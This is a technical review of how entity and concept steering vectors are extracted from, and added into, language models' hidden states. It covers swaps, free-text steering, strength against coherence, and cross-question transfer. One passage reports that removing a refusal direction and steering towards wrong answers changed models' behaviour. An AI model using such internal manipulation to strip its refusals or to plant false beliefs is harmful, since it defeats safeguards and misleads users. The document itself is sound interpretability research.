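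Averaging activations over many texts about an entity probably doesn't cancel out everything else. Texts about Japan mention Tokyo, the yen and Japanese companies far more often than other texts do, so even a very large average would keep some of those associations. Subtracting an average over general text also removes only the shift that all text shares. If every source prompt begins "Tell me about", the baseline has to come from prompts that begin the same way, or part of the prompt's contribution stays in the vector.

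### One word, one template or fifty sentences

Two studies from 2026 compared the contexts from which vectors can be extracted. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, recorded hidden states for nearly 10,000 words in five GPT-style models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and five BERT-style models, which read text in both directions. They presented each word in three kinds of context: by itself, in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 sentences from web text, whose states they averaged. They then trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of the words, such as how common, concrete or pleasant they are.

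Probes scored lowest on words without context. Adding context raised their median score by 0.11 and improved scores for all 58 properties. Scores are on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction, after subtracting what the same probes achieved with shuffled labels. The 50-sentence average consistently beat the template, and the final layer was never the best one to read from.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, found the opposite ranking of templates and averages. They had eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters repeatedly pick, from 16 nouns, the two most closely related to a given noun. They used each model's choices to calculate the similarity between any two of 5,000 nouns, then compared this with the similarity between the nouns' hidden states. The correlation, averaged over layers and models, was 0.35 for states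 averaged over 50 sentences, 0.43 for the question about the word's meaning, and 0.46 for the task instructions. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network with the fixed prompts, and about 72% of the way through with averaged sentences.

Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over sentences dilutes a word's representation by mixing its senses and topics. There may also be a simpler reason. Before measuring similarity, they subtracted the average over all nouns, which removes most of a fixed prompt's contribution because it is roughly the same for every noun. Fifty sentences about "bank" contribute something different from fifty about "river", and that difference remains after the subtraction.

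The two studies use the vectors differently, so their results don't really conflict. A probe can learn to ignore the dimensions that contain leftover context, but a similarity score uses every dimension, as does steering, which adds the whole vector to the hidden state. This is a reason to extract entity vectors with a fixed prompt and a matching baseline, although neither study tested steering and both used ordinary words instead of names.

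A fixed prompt also lets the researcher specify which entity a name refers to. If the vector comes from the name's own tokens, the clarification has to come before the name, as in "Tell me about the country of Georgia". An average over random sentences containing "Georgia" would mix the country with the American state.

### The end of the prompt or the name itself

A common recipe in 2026 reads from neither the name nor a collection of sentences. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied whether models notice when someone injects a concept into their hidden states, and made vectors for 500 words such as "bread", "justice" and "orchids". Following earlier work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, they give the model the prompt "Tell me about X", formatted as a chat message, and record the hidden state at the last token of the whole prompt. They subtract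 the average of the same state over 100 unrelated nouns:

v = h(X) − h̄(baseline)
h := h + αv

Most experiments in Gemma 3 27B use layer 37 of 62 and α = 4, because the model most often both detected and named the injected concept with that combination. Each vector has 5,376 numbers, and the average norm is 4,664.

As in the worked example, this recipe cancels the prompt, but what remains depends on the token position. The last token comes after the name, where the model is about to begin its answer. By layer 37, the state there may represent something like "start talking about bread" more than bread itself. That is enough for a test in which the model has to name the concept, but may not be enough for answering questions about an entity.

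The vectors are also related to one another, even though their average similarity is close to zero. The cosine similarity between two of them has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.014 for random directions in 5,376 dimensions. Many pairs of concepts are therefore clearly similar, and many others are clearly opposed. Macar and colleagues found one axis that accounts for 18% of the variation, with concrete objects, science and computer code at one end and abstract concepts at the other. Subtracting the average noun vector can't remove this variation, because nouns differ in their position along the axis. A vector for "garlic" will therefore contain some general concreteness as well as what is specific to garlic.

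Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ran a related experiment with vectors from the name itself. Their prompt, "tell me something about", is almost the same, but they record the hidden state at the noun, averaging over its tokens if there are several. They subtract the mean over their list of 32 nouns, which includes Zurich and America, and divide by the length of the result:

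v = (h(noun) − μ) / ‖h(noun) − μ‖

They skip the division for Gemma 3, whose hidden states are very long.

The best layers differed greatly between the studies. Singh and colleagues tested layers throughout five models, and the models reported injections most accurately when these were made between layers 2 and 8. In Gemma 3 27B, which Macar and colleagues steered at layer 37, the best layers were 8 and 2 in two versions of the task, although the search included layers 32 and 40. This fits the patching results, in which replacements at the name's position stopped working in late layers. But the studies also differ in their concepts, their wording and what they counted as success, so the position of the recording may not fully explain the difference in layers.

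Vectors extracted from neighbouring tokens can differ greatly in how well they work. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, extracted vectors for 512 concepts from Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts with and without an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." They compared the last four tokens of the prompt, which mark the start of the model's reply: a marker that opens the header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The opening marker worked for 75% of fears and 73% of moods, while the closing marker worked for only 10% of fears but 99% of moods.

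Their solution is to choose, at each layer, the token that attends most to the instruction:

t_ℓ = argmax_t max_p Σⱼ A_tj(p)

Here A_tj(p) is the attention weight from token t to token j of the instruction in prompt p. This method raised the average success rate to 78.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best single token. Most of that gain comes from letting the token vary by type of concept, since choosing the best fixed token separately for each type, such as fears or moods, would already give about 73%. Nearly all of the rest comes from one type, experts in academic subjects. Also using the attention weights as graded labels when training the vectors raised success to about 95%.

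The 512 concepts are fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a vector can replace an entity's name in a factual question. Choosing the token by attention could still be useful for names. If the vector has to come from the end of the prompt, the token that attends most to "Japan" is a more sensible choice than the last one.

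### Training a vector instead of recording one

All of these vectors come from states that the model computed. The alternative is to specify an output and use gradient descent to find a vector that produces it. An early example for entities is REMEDI (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023), which learns to convert a statement about an entity into a vector. When the prompt names that entity, adding the vector to the entity's representation makes the model write as if the statement were true.

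Training can find vectors that no pair of prompts would give, but a trained vector can easily score well for the wrong reason. Turner and colleagues describe 2022 work by Subramani, Suresh and Peters, who trained a separate vector for each sentence that made an unmodified model reproduce the sentence almost perfectly. Morand and colleagues trained a vector, starting from noise, until a model could spell a name from it. In both cases the vector only had to produce the right text. If a researcher trains a vector for Japan on questions about its capital, the result may just be a vector for the word "Tokyo". Testing it on held-out questions about other attributes would reveal this.

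### What an experimenter has to report

"We added a vector for Japan" does not describe an experiment that anyone could repeat. These four settings, all for vectors that the researchers recorded and then added, show how much the details vary:

| Study and model | Layer | Where the vector comes from | Baseline | Scaled to length 1? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues, GPT-2-XL | 16 | Each token of "weddings" | A blank space | No | 1 |
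| Jorgensen and colleagues, Llama-2 7B | 25 | All tokens of fantasy stories, averaged | Average over training text | No | 3 |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 37 | Last token of the prompt | Average over 100 nouns | No | 4 |
| Singh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | Tokens of the noun, averaged | Average over 32 nouns | Yes | 2 |

The strengths in the last column aren't comparable. In Gemma, α = 4 adds a vector with an average length of about 18,700, while in Llama-3.1-70B, α = 2 adds one with a length of exactly 2. These lengths are also hard to interpret without the length of the hidden state that receives the vector, so the ratio α‖v‖/‖h‖ is the most useful number to give.

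A description of an entity vector should give the layer and position where the vector is read and the layer and position where it is added, because these can differ. Jorgensen and colleagues read from every token of their stories but add the result only at the final token of the prompt. Singh and colleagues read from the noun and add the vector at every token of the closing question. The description should also give the baseline words and say whether they appeared in the same prompt as the entity, because subtracting the baseline cancels the prompt's contribution only if they did.

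Of the many layers tested, layer 37 was the best for getting Gemma to notice and name a concept, but a different layer could do best on a different test. To report results fairly, researchers need to give the criterion they used to choose these values and measure the final result on entities and prompts they didn't use in choosing them.

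## What does a model say when an entity vector is put into another prompt?

Researchers use entity vectors in other prompts in two ways. In a swap, the vector replaces the one for the entity the prompt is about, and the model should answer the same question about the new entity. Researchers also add the vector while the model writes freely, which counts as a success if the text brings up the entity or its topic. Swaps are the stricter test, but they succeed far more often in the published experiments, probably because they put a natural hidden state where the model would normally have one.

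### Swapping one entity for another

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested swaps in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. To find the hidden states that carry the entity, they added noise to the embeddings of the name, which makes the correct answer less likely. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

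score(h) = P(answer | noisy name, h restored) − P(answer | noisy name)

Almost all the high-scoring states were at the name's own tokens in the early and middle layers, so Wang and Xu used layers 0 to 14 of 32 for their swaps.

Each swap involves two prompts that differ in both entity and relation, such as "The currency of Japan is" and "The capital of France is". Wang and Xu record hidden states at the last token of "Japan" in the source prompt and write them over every token of "France" in the target prompt, throughout the fifteen layers. They then compare the model's top next token with the one it gives when the prompt simply reads "The capital of Japan is". This table gives the share of swaps in which the two match, for both of the wordings they tried:

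| Relation | "The [relation] of [name] is" | "Given [name], its [relation] is" |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| Food to country | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| Company to headquarters | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Product to company | 92.4% | 97.3% |
| Landmark to country | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Fruit to colour | 94.1% | 95.3% |

Only prompts that put the relation before the name, such as "The currency of Japan is", really test whether a vector still works when the question changes. In these prompts, the hidden state at "Japan" can contain information about the question. In "Given Japan, its currency is", nothing about currencies comes before the name, so the hidden state at "Japan" would be the same if the prompt went on to ask about capitals. Inserting that state is nearly the same as typing the name. The few failures with this wording presumably arise because Wang and Xu average the vectors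 and write a single one over names of several tokens. Accuracy averages 94.6% with the relation first and 96.5% with the name first, so the information about the question seems to do little harm.

This success is partly due to how much was replaced. Overwriting fifteen layers leaves almost no information about France for later positions to use, whereas patching one layer leaves the states below it intact. Wang and Xu also kept only facts the model gets right in both wordings, scored only the first token of the answer, and had few examples for some relations (22 foods in Mistral and 24 in Llama).

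The relation can be swapped in much the same way. When the states at the relation's tokens were replaced in layers 0 to 10, the model's answer matched its answer to the retyped prompt 92–95% of the time. Replacing both the relation and the entity gave a match 88.5–92.7% of the time. Copying the late-layer state at the final position gave the highest match rate, 99–100%, but Agarwal found that this state mostly holds the finished answer.

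Wang and Xu also used an entity vector to make models accept false statements. When a prompt states that the capital of France is Berlin and then asks for the capital, the models mostly still answer Paris. Across 3,000 invented facts, the stated answer became more likely than the original in only 14–19% of cases, depending on the wording. Wang and Xu suggest that the model has already retrieved "Paris" by the time it reaches "is", and that this conflicts with the word that follows. They replaced the late-layer states at "is" with the average of the early-layer states at "Berlin", which made the stated answer more likely than the original in 66–69% of cases.

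An early-layer vector should be of little use so late in the network if the model has to look up a fact about the entity. Here the answer is Berlin, so the model doesn't have to look up anything about it.

### Swapping an entity that the prompt never names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) swapped an entity that the model has to infer. Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. To find out whether the model infers the state first, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but imitates the model's MLPs.

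In the Dallas prompt, researchers found features for Dallas, Texas, capitals and outputting "Austin", and grouped features with related meanings. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the capitals group left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the model no longer output a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to identify the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with "Austin", changing the state features should not have produced California's capital. But they also found signs of such a memorised shortcut operating alongside the two-step route through the state.

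Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with other places. When the new place was not a US state, its features sometimes needed stronger steering to change the answer. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanisms active in the original prompt. If that is right, how strongly an entity vector must be applied depends partly on how similar the new entity is to the old one.

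This swap isn't made at a single layer, because one transcoder feature can write to many. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen "intervention layer" and let the model run normally after it. Below that layer, the direct effects on other features match their circuit diagram by construction, so the match is weak evidence for the diagram. The method doesn't guarantee the model's final answer in this way, so "Sacramento" is the best evidence in the experiment.

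Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports a similar experiment in which a California feature again produced "Sacramento". Suppressing the Texas features without adding another state produced "Albany", the capital of New York. The request for a capital remained, and the model still named one. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that an inserted entity worked, unless the new answer matches that entity.

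Wang and Xu report success rates over hundreds of facts, but only for named entities and in smaller, older models. Lindsey and colleagues studied a much more capable model, but they present selected cases and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Swapping an object in a picture

Vision-language models allow the same kind of test on things shown in a picture rather than mentioned in the text. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) used LLaVA-Next 7B, which connects the language model Vicuna 7B to an image encoder. The encoder turns a picture into a series of image tokens, which the language model processes together with the text.

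They built each vector from two classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For "pizza" and "hay", for example, they would average the hidden states over the image tokens of many pizza pictures and subtract the average for hay. They would then add the result at every image token of a hay picture and ask the model questions about the picture. They did this for 50 random pairs of classes, and GPT-4o-mini rated how coherent the answers were and how far they had moved towards the new class.

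When Rajaram and colleagues used a class vector to steer a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The description kept the outdoor setting, which is a good reason to add a difference between two classes instead of replacing the image tokens' states with those from a pizza picture. Similarly, when they steered a picture of a cannon on dry land with a sparse autoencoder feature related to water, the model described a moat. The class vectors were not single features, but about 20 autoencoder features were enough to reproduce most of a vector's effect.

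Steering worked best in the earlier layers and weakened with depth. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at different layers. This ruined the model's descriptions in the early layers, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. They conclude that by then the model has moved the information it needs from the image tokens to the text tokens. The steering results support this, but the zeroing test is indirect evidence because a model can describe the wrong object coherently.

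Vectors made from text did no better than a random vector when added at the image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues tried both the difference between two class names' unembedding vectors and the difference between the hidden states that the names produce as text. The model therefore represents a pizza in a picture and the word "pizza" quite differently, at least in the layers where steering works. The two representations become more alike in deeper layers, but changing the image tokens there has little effect.

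### Adding a concept to free text

The best-known example of adding an entity to a model's output is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature fixed far above its normal range. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) describes this as a model rationalising a steered identity.

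The demonstration showed that steering with one feature could make a model bring up the bridge throughout a conversation, but it did not show whether steering worked better than telling the model to talk about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two per model, from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For methods that need training data, GPT-4o-mini helped generate 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each method then had to work the concept into responses to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

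score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. A response that gets full marks for the instruction and fluency but only 1 for the concept scores 1.5. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0, so Golden Gate Claude at its most single-minded would have done badly. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

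Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method that came close was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Vectors computed as differences between averages, which most studies of entities use, did considerably worse, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still. However, the difference vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present in a text, so a direction can be very good for recognising a concept and still be poor for producing text about it.

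ReFT-r1 tries to make one direction w do both. During training, it measures how strongly each hidden state points along w, averages the k highest values, and adds w to every state in proportion to that average:

h_i := h_i + (1/k) ‖TopK(ReLU(h · w))‖₁ w

Training adjusts w until adding it makes the example texts about the concept more likely. A difference between averages depends only on how the two sets of texts differ, and is calculated without testing its effect on the output.

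AxBench is a fair test of controlling a model's output but a poor test of entity vectors, because many of its concepts aren't entities. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, decided not to reuse its concept list because it includes concepts such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". The comparison with prompting also matters less for entities. Anyone who wants a model to discuss Japan can mention Japan in the prompt, and researchers usually insert a vector for Japan to learn how the model represents the country.

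Newer methods, such as the attention-guided vectors of Davarmanesh and colleagues, have improved on simple vector addition. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, need neither training nor recorded hidden states. They take the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U for a few words S that express the concept, add them up, and keep only the sign of each number:

τ = sign(Σ_{t∈S} W_U[t])

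The method adds τ inside the attention blocks of a band of middle layers, just before each block's output matrix, until the concept appears in the text. In Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B, this produced fluent text containing the concept 60–77% of the time. Gemma continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a trip to a supermarket when given the vector for food, and with a hospital visit to a mother in pain when given the vector for emotion.

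The test used twelve broad concepts and let the model continue a text freely, with no instruction to follow, so it doesn't show that steering has caught up with prompting. The vector is made from output words, and there is no particular reason to expect it to represent an entity in a way that lets the model answer questions about it.

Nalagatla and colleagues found almost no relation between the hidden-state dimensions that best detect a concept and those that help produce it (rank correlation 0.01–0.11). Flipping the signs of the detecting dimensions made the concept's words less likely, but setting them to the signs that indicate the concept did not make those words more likely. A direction that removes an entity from a model's output may therefore be the wrong one for adding it.

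### Strength against coherence

Adding a vector, unlike replacing a hidden state, requires a choice of strength. If the strength is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the text falls apart. Part of the reason is that each layer rescales the hidden state before reading it. Suppose the vector v is perpendicular to the hidden state h, and let r = α‖v‖/‖h‖ be its relative strength. After rescaling to length 1, the original state contributes a component of length

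1/√(1 + r²)

This is 0.89 for r = 0.5, 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.24 for r = 4. At high strength, later layers receive mostly the vector and little of the prompt. Adding the same vector at every new token also makes the hidden states at different tokens more alike. The model may then lose track of what it has just written, which would help explain why over-steered models often repeat themselves.

In one of Ou's experiments, the prompt asks a reasoning model, which is trained to write out its thinking before it answers, for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone. At every step of generation, Ou adds a vector for another topic, such as a quark. The vector is calculated in a standard way, by taking the average hidden state at the end of "Write a haiku about a quark" and subtracting the average of the same state over eight topics. A successful result would be a readable haiku about quarks.

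After a wider search on two pairs of topics, Ou tried two layers and two strengths on all eight pairs, 32 settings in total. In 26 of them, the text degenerated into repetition. In the other six, the text stayed coherent, and the model named the topic in the prompt when asked to repeat the request it had been given. No setting gave a coherent haiku about the injected topic. The closest result came from adding "semiconductor" to a request about antibiotics. The model still named an antibiotic as the requested topic, but wrote a line of prose about a semiconductor device with a chip. Adding the vector at several layers at once did not help.

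The trade-off may be avoidable. Ou ran this test as a baseline for a different method. That method removes what the hidden states for different prompts share and adds the rest over a span of layers, only while the model reads the end of the prompt. With it, four of the models wrote about the injected topic in 99% of cases at normal strength. An author also has less reason to tune a baseline carefully than a new method. Still, the result shows that the usual recipe can fail badly when the vector has to override a topic that the prompt states explicitly.

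Similar problems arise when the vector has to change a fact. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) paired the correct answer to each of 150 PopQA questions with a plausible wrong one, then steered models towards the wrong answer. This worked 14–33% of the time in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, averaged over six steering strengths. At the highest strength, 55% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent. The swaps in Wang and Xu's experiments produced the intended answer over 90% of the time, although the models and questions were different. Their task was also easier, because the vector only had to change the entity in the question and the model could then find the answer.

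Fan and colleagues measured the trade-off on a much larger scale. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using two kinds of vector and 18 or 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million responses in total. GPT-5-nano labelled each response as missing the concept, coherent and including the concept, or incoherent. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600.

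As the steering strength increased, responses steadily became less likely to leave out the concept but more likely to be incoherent. The success rate rose and then fell. Across all strengths, it was only 11–23%, depending on the model and the kind of vector. Many of those strengths were clearly too low or too high, so careful tuning should do better. But the best strength varied a lot between concepts, and for some the range between too weak and too strong was very small. The strength needed also depended on the kind of vector. In Qwen and Gemma, it was about 20 times as high for the weights of a trained probe as for a difference between averages.

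Success rates also depended on the type of concept. They were 7–15% for surface features such as emojis or capital letters, and 13–27% for personas and topics. None of these three groups involves replacing one entity with another, although entities would fit most naturally with the topics.

Fan and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable after a few tokens. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering, compared the hidden states at several layers, and trained a classifier on the differences. For concepts outside its training data, the classifier reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 means perfect prediction of all three outcomes. Searching for the right strength then takes much less computation, because the researcher can abandon most bad settings before the model has written a full response.

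### Can a model name the concept that was injected?

Models can sometimes name an injected concept, but researchers dispute whether this requires awareness of their own hidden states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey found that Claude models could sometimes, but not reliably, report an injected concept. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* presents his paper as evidence of introspection. In the follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength and both detected and correctly named 4.6%, with no false alarms. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusals, these figures rose to 63.8% and 24.1%, with 7.3% false alarms. Detection and naming depend on largely different mechanisms. Naming is less surprising, because a vector for "bread" added late in the network can directly make the word "bread" more likely. Singh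 and colleagues added trials in which unusual text in the prompt, rather than a vector, pushed the model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often reported these as injections too. The models may therefore detect that something is odd without being able to tell that someone has changed their hidden states. Training can make the reports far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B until it detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training. The training did not make it resist injections, however, and steering towards wrong answers on PopQA worked more often after training in all five models they tested.

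## How much of an entity's effect carries over to a different question?

Wang and Xu's swaps usually gave the same top answer as retyping the prompt with the new name. This shows that an entity vector can change an answer, but not how much of the real name's effect it reproduces. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", Paris is 100 times as likely as Tokyo, and that typing "Japan" instead would make Tokyo 10,000 times as likely as Paris. The real name then shifts the odds by a factor of a million. A vector that shifts them by a factor of 1,000 has only half that effect on a logarithmic scale, but it makes Tokyo ten times as likely as Paris, so the top answer matches. A vector with slightly less than a third of the effect leaves Paris on top, so it scores the same as a vector with no effect.

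A changed answer also doesn't rule out simple association, in which "Tokyo" becomes more likely whatever the question. Chen and colleagues address both problems by typing the new name into the target question and measuring how the probabilities change. This gives the true effect of the entity in that question, so they can calculate how much of it a transferred change reproduces.

### Comparing a transfer with the real name

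Their example uses two pieces of software, SLIB and JDeveloper. The source question is "What is the programming language for SLIB?" and the target question is "What is the name of SLIB's developer?" They run the source question once with each name and subtract the hidden states halfway through the network:

Δ = H(source, JDeveloper) − H(source, SLIB)

H contains the hidden states at every token, so Δ has one vector per token. These vectors are zero before the name, where the two prompts are identical. Chen and colleagues average Δ over two source questions, matching tokens by their relative position because the questions are worded differently.

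They then compare two ways of using the result. *Hidden reuse* adds Δ to the hidden states of the target question, which still contains "SLIB", and lets the remaining layers run. *Direct reuse* skips those layers and adds the change in the source question's output scores to the target question's. The standard account of factual recall is that later layers extract whichever attribute the question is about. If so, hidden reuse should do much better than direct reuse when the two questions are about different attributes.

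The measure is an answer contrast. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle Corporation and its programming language is Java, so for the developer question the contrast is

c = log P(Oracle Corporation) − log P(Java)

where P is the probability of the complete answer. For the language question, the two answers change places. The effect of the new name, δ, is the contrast with "JDeveloper" in the question minus the contrast with "SLIB". It is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

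Here are some invented numbers:

| | Developer question: change towards "Oracle Corporation" | Language question: change towards "Java" |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "JDeveloper" | +5 | −1 |
| Adding the transferred change | +3 | −3 |

The transfer is wrong by 2 nats on each question. Predicting no change would be wrong by 5 nats on one and 1 on the other, or 3 on average, so the transfer reduces the average error by a third.

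This score hides something important. In the example, "JDeveloper" makes the model think of Oracle even when the question is about the programming language. Chen and colleagues separate this kind of association from the part that depends on the question:

s = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
h = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

The shared part h is the shift common to both questions, here (5 + 1)/2 = 3 nats towards Oracle. The selective part s is each question's shift towards its own answer, here (5 − 1)/2 = 2 nats. For the transferred change, h is also 3 but s is 0. It reproduces all of the association with Oracle and none of the difference between the two questions, yet it is still scored as removing a third of the error.

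### About half of the effect transfers

The main experiments used factual questions from a public dataset, ZsRE, arranged in 99 blocks. Each block combined two name replacements with two relations to make four target questions. In the main tests, the source questions always asked about the other relation in the block, not the one in the target question. The blocks came in three batches of 35, 33 and 31, with new entities in each. Chen and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B), Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B).

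In the first batch, predicting no change for Qwen 0.5B gave an average error of 2.869 nats. Hidden reuse reduced this by 45%, to 1.572. The real name changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 18, and the prediction from hidden reuse is off by a factor of about 5. Direct reuse had an error of 2.923, slightly worse than predicting no change. Hidden reuse of the change for a different pair of names was also worse, at 3.269, so the benefit depends on transferring the right entity.

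The next table shows the share of the error that hidden reuse removed. The ranges cover all three batches, but the chat column covers only the first.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text with BOS token | Chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38–45% | – | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40–50% | 57–66% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2–22% | 58–68% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42–51% | – | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46–50% | 41–54% | 20% |
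| Gemma 2 9B | −6 to 14% | 65–69% | 52% |

Gemma goes from worst to best when it gets its usual BOS token, which the original protocol left out. Many attention heads direct their spare attention to the first token, and earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that Gemma 2 performs worse without its BOS token. With the new name typed in, Gemma 2B ranked a correct answer first among the candidates for 42 of 140 questions without the token and 91 with it. The first Gemma results therefore mostly reflect a malfunctioning model. The token also increases the real name's effect, so the percentages in the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

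The chat format has less consistent effects. It raises the share for Llama 1B but more than halves it for Llama 8B. The format changes several things at once, including the instruction and the token that ends the answer, so it is hard to say what causes the drop. Reports that an entity vector works should state the exact format and preferably test a second one.

In the median block, the transfer removed 32–51% of the error for Qwen and Llama in plain text and 61–64% for Gemma with the BOS token, so these averages don't depend on a few easy cases. But in the third batch, the transfer didn't clearly improve on the no-change prediction in plain text for any of the three small models.

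Hidden reuse did better than direct reuse mostly because the source and target questions asked for different attributes. When they asked for the same attribute, the gap shrank from 0.55–5.05 nats to 0.20–0.90 nats, except for Gemma without its BOS token. This fits the idea that the later layers carry out the question-specific step. If the source question already asks for the developer, its output scores contain most of what the target's later layers would have computed. A planned test of the remaining gap failed on all six models.

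### Where the other half goes

A transfer at the input reproduces the whole effect, and the share falls as the transfer moves deeper. Chen and colleagues measured this in the first batch, with each model in its default format and with a more exact method that matches the tokens of the two names one to one. The table gives the range across the six models:

| Depth | Change transferred at the name and all later tokens | Change transferred at the name only | Target's own change at the name only |
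|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One quarter | 66–81% | 47–76% | 55–81% |
| One half | 46–70% | 28–54% | 32–58% |
| Three quarters | 14–53% | −2 to 20% | −1 to 21% |

In the last column, the change comes from the target question itself, with the new name typed in. Even this change reproduces only 32–58% of the effect when added at the name alone at half depth. The change from a different question does almost as well, reproducing 2 to 7 percentage points less in each model.

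Most of the shortfall at half depth therefore arises because attention has already copied some information about the entity to later tokens, so the name's tokens no longer account for the whole effect. The entity representation itself seems to carry over very well to a different question, which is much more encouraging for entity vectors than the headline figure of about half.

The question makes a large difference at the later tokens. Seven eighths of the way through the model, the target's own change at the tokens after the name reproduces 62–90% of the effect. The corresponding change from a question about the other relation does far worse, and in the two larger Qwen and Llama models it is worse than no change. We would expect this if late states mostly contain the answer to the question in which they were recorded, as Agarwal's experiments suggested.

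If the state at the name is portable, the source prompt may not need to be a question about a particular attribute. Chen and colleagues tried "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?" as source prompts. In plain text, these removed 39–45% of the error for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, compared with 42–51% for questions about the other relation. For both Gemma models with the BOS token, the neutral prompts were at least as good as questions in the first batch. They did worse on Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B. So for models of 7 billion parameters or more, the neutral prompts that many researchers already use to extract entity vectors work about as well as questions, or only slightly worse.

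### One vector against one vector per token

The results so far all come from transferring a separate vector for each token. Most steering experiments use a single vector, which is easier to store, average and reuse. Chen and colleagues tested the simplest single-vector version, taking the change at the last token of the name and adding it at full strength to every token from the name onward. On all six models, the error was larger than with no change, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4.

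The likely reason is that typing a new name doesn't change every later token in the same way or by the same amount. A vector that is the right size for the end of "JDeveloper" is probably much too large for a question mark. Two further results support this. When Chen and colleagues tuned the strength, the best values were between one eighth and one half of the original. When they kept the vector's direction but gave it the correct length at each token, the vector reliably beat the no-change prediction on five of the six models.

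They then made a serious attempt to find a single vector that works. They built 90 versions, which differed in where they read the vector, how many contexts they averaged over, where they added it and how strongly. They chose the best version for each model on the first batch and tested it on the other two:

| Model | Best single vector | One vector per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 13% | 47% |
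| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48% | 70% |

The token-aligned change had a clear advantage on every model except Llama 8B. The comparison somewhat favors the aligned change, which also includes the tokens after the name. But when both methods changed only the name's tokens, separate vectors still reduced the error by 0.30–0.49 nats more than a single vector at its original strength. The comparison also favors the single vectors in one way, because four of the six winning ones used the correct length at each token, which comes from the aligned change and wouldn't be available to an ordinary steering vector.

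All the names in this study differ in at least two tokens, so the results don't show that one vector is inadequate for "France". For a name like "Mandelbrot", a researcher should keep a vector for each token if possible. With this method, one entity can replace another only if their names have the same number of tokens.

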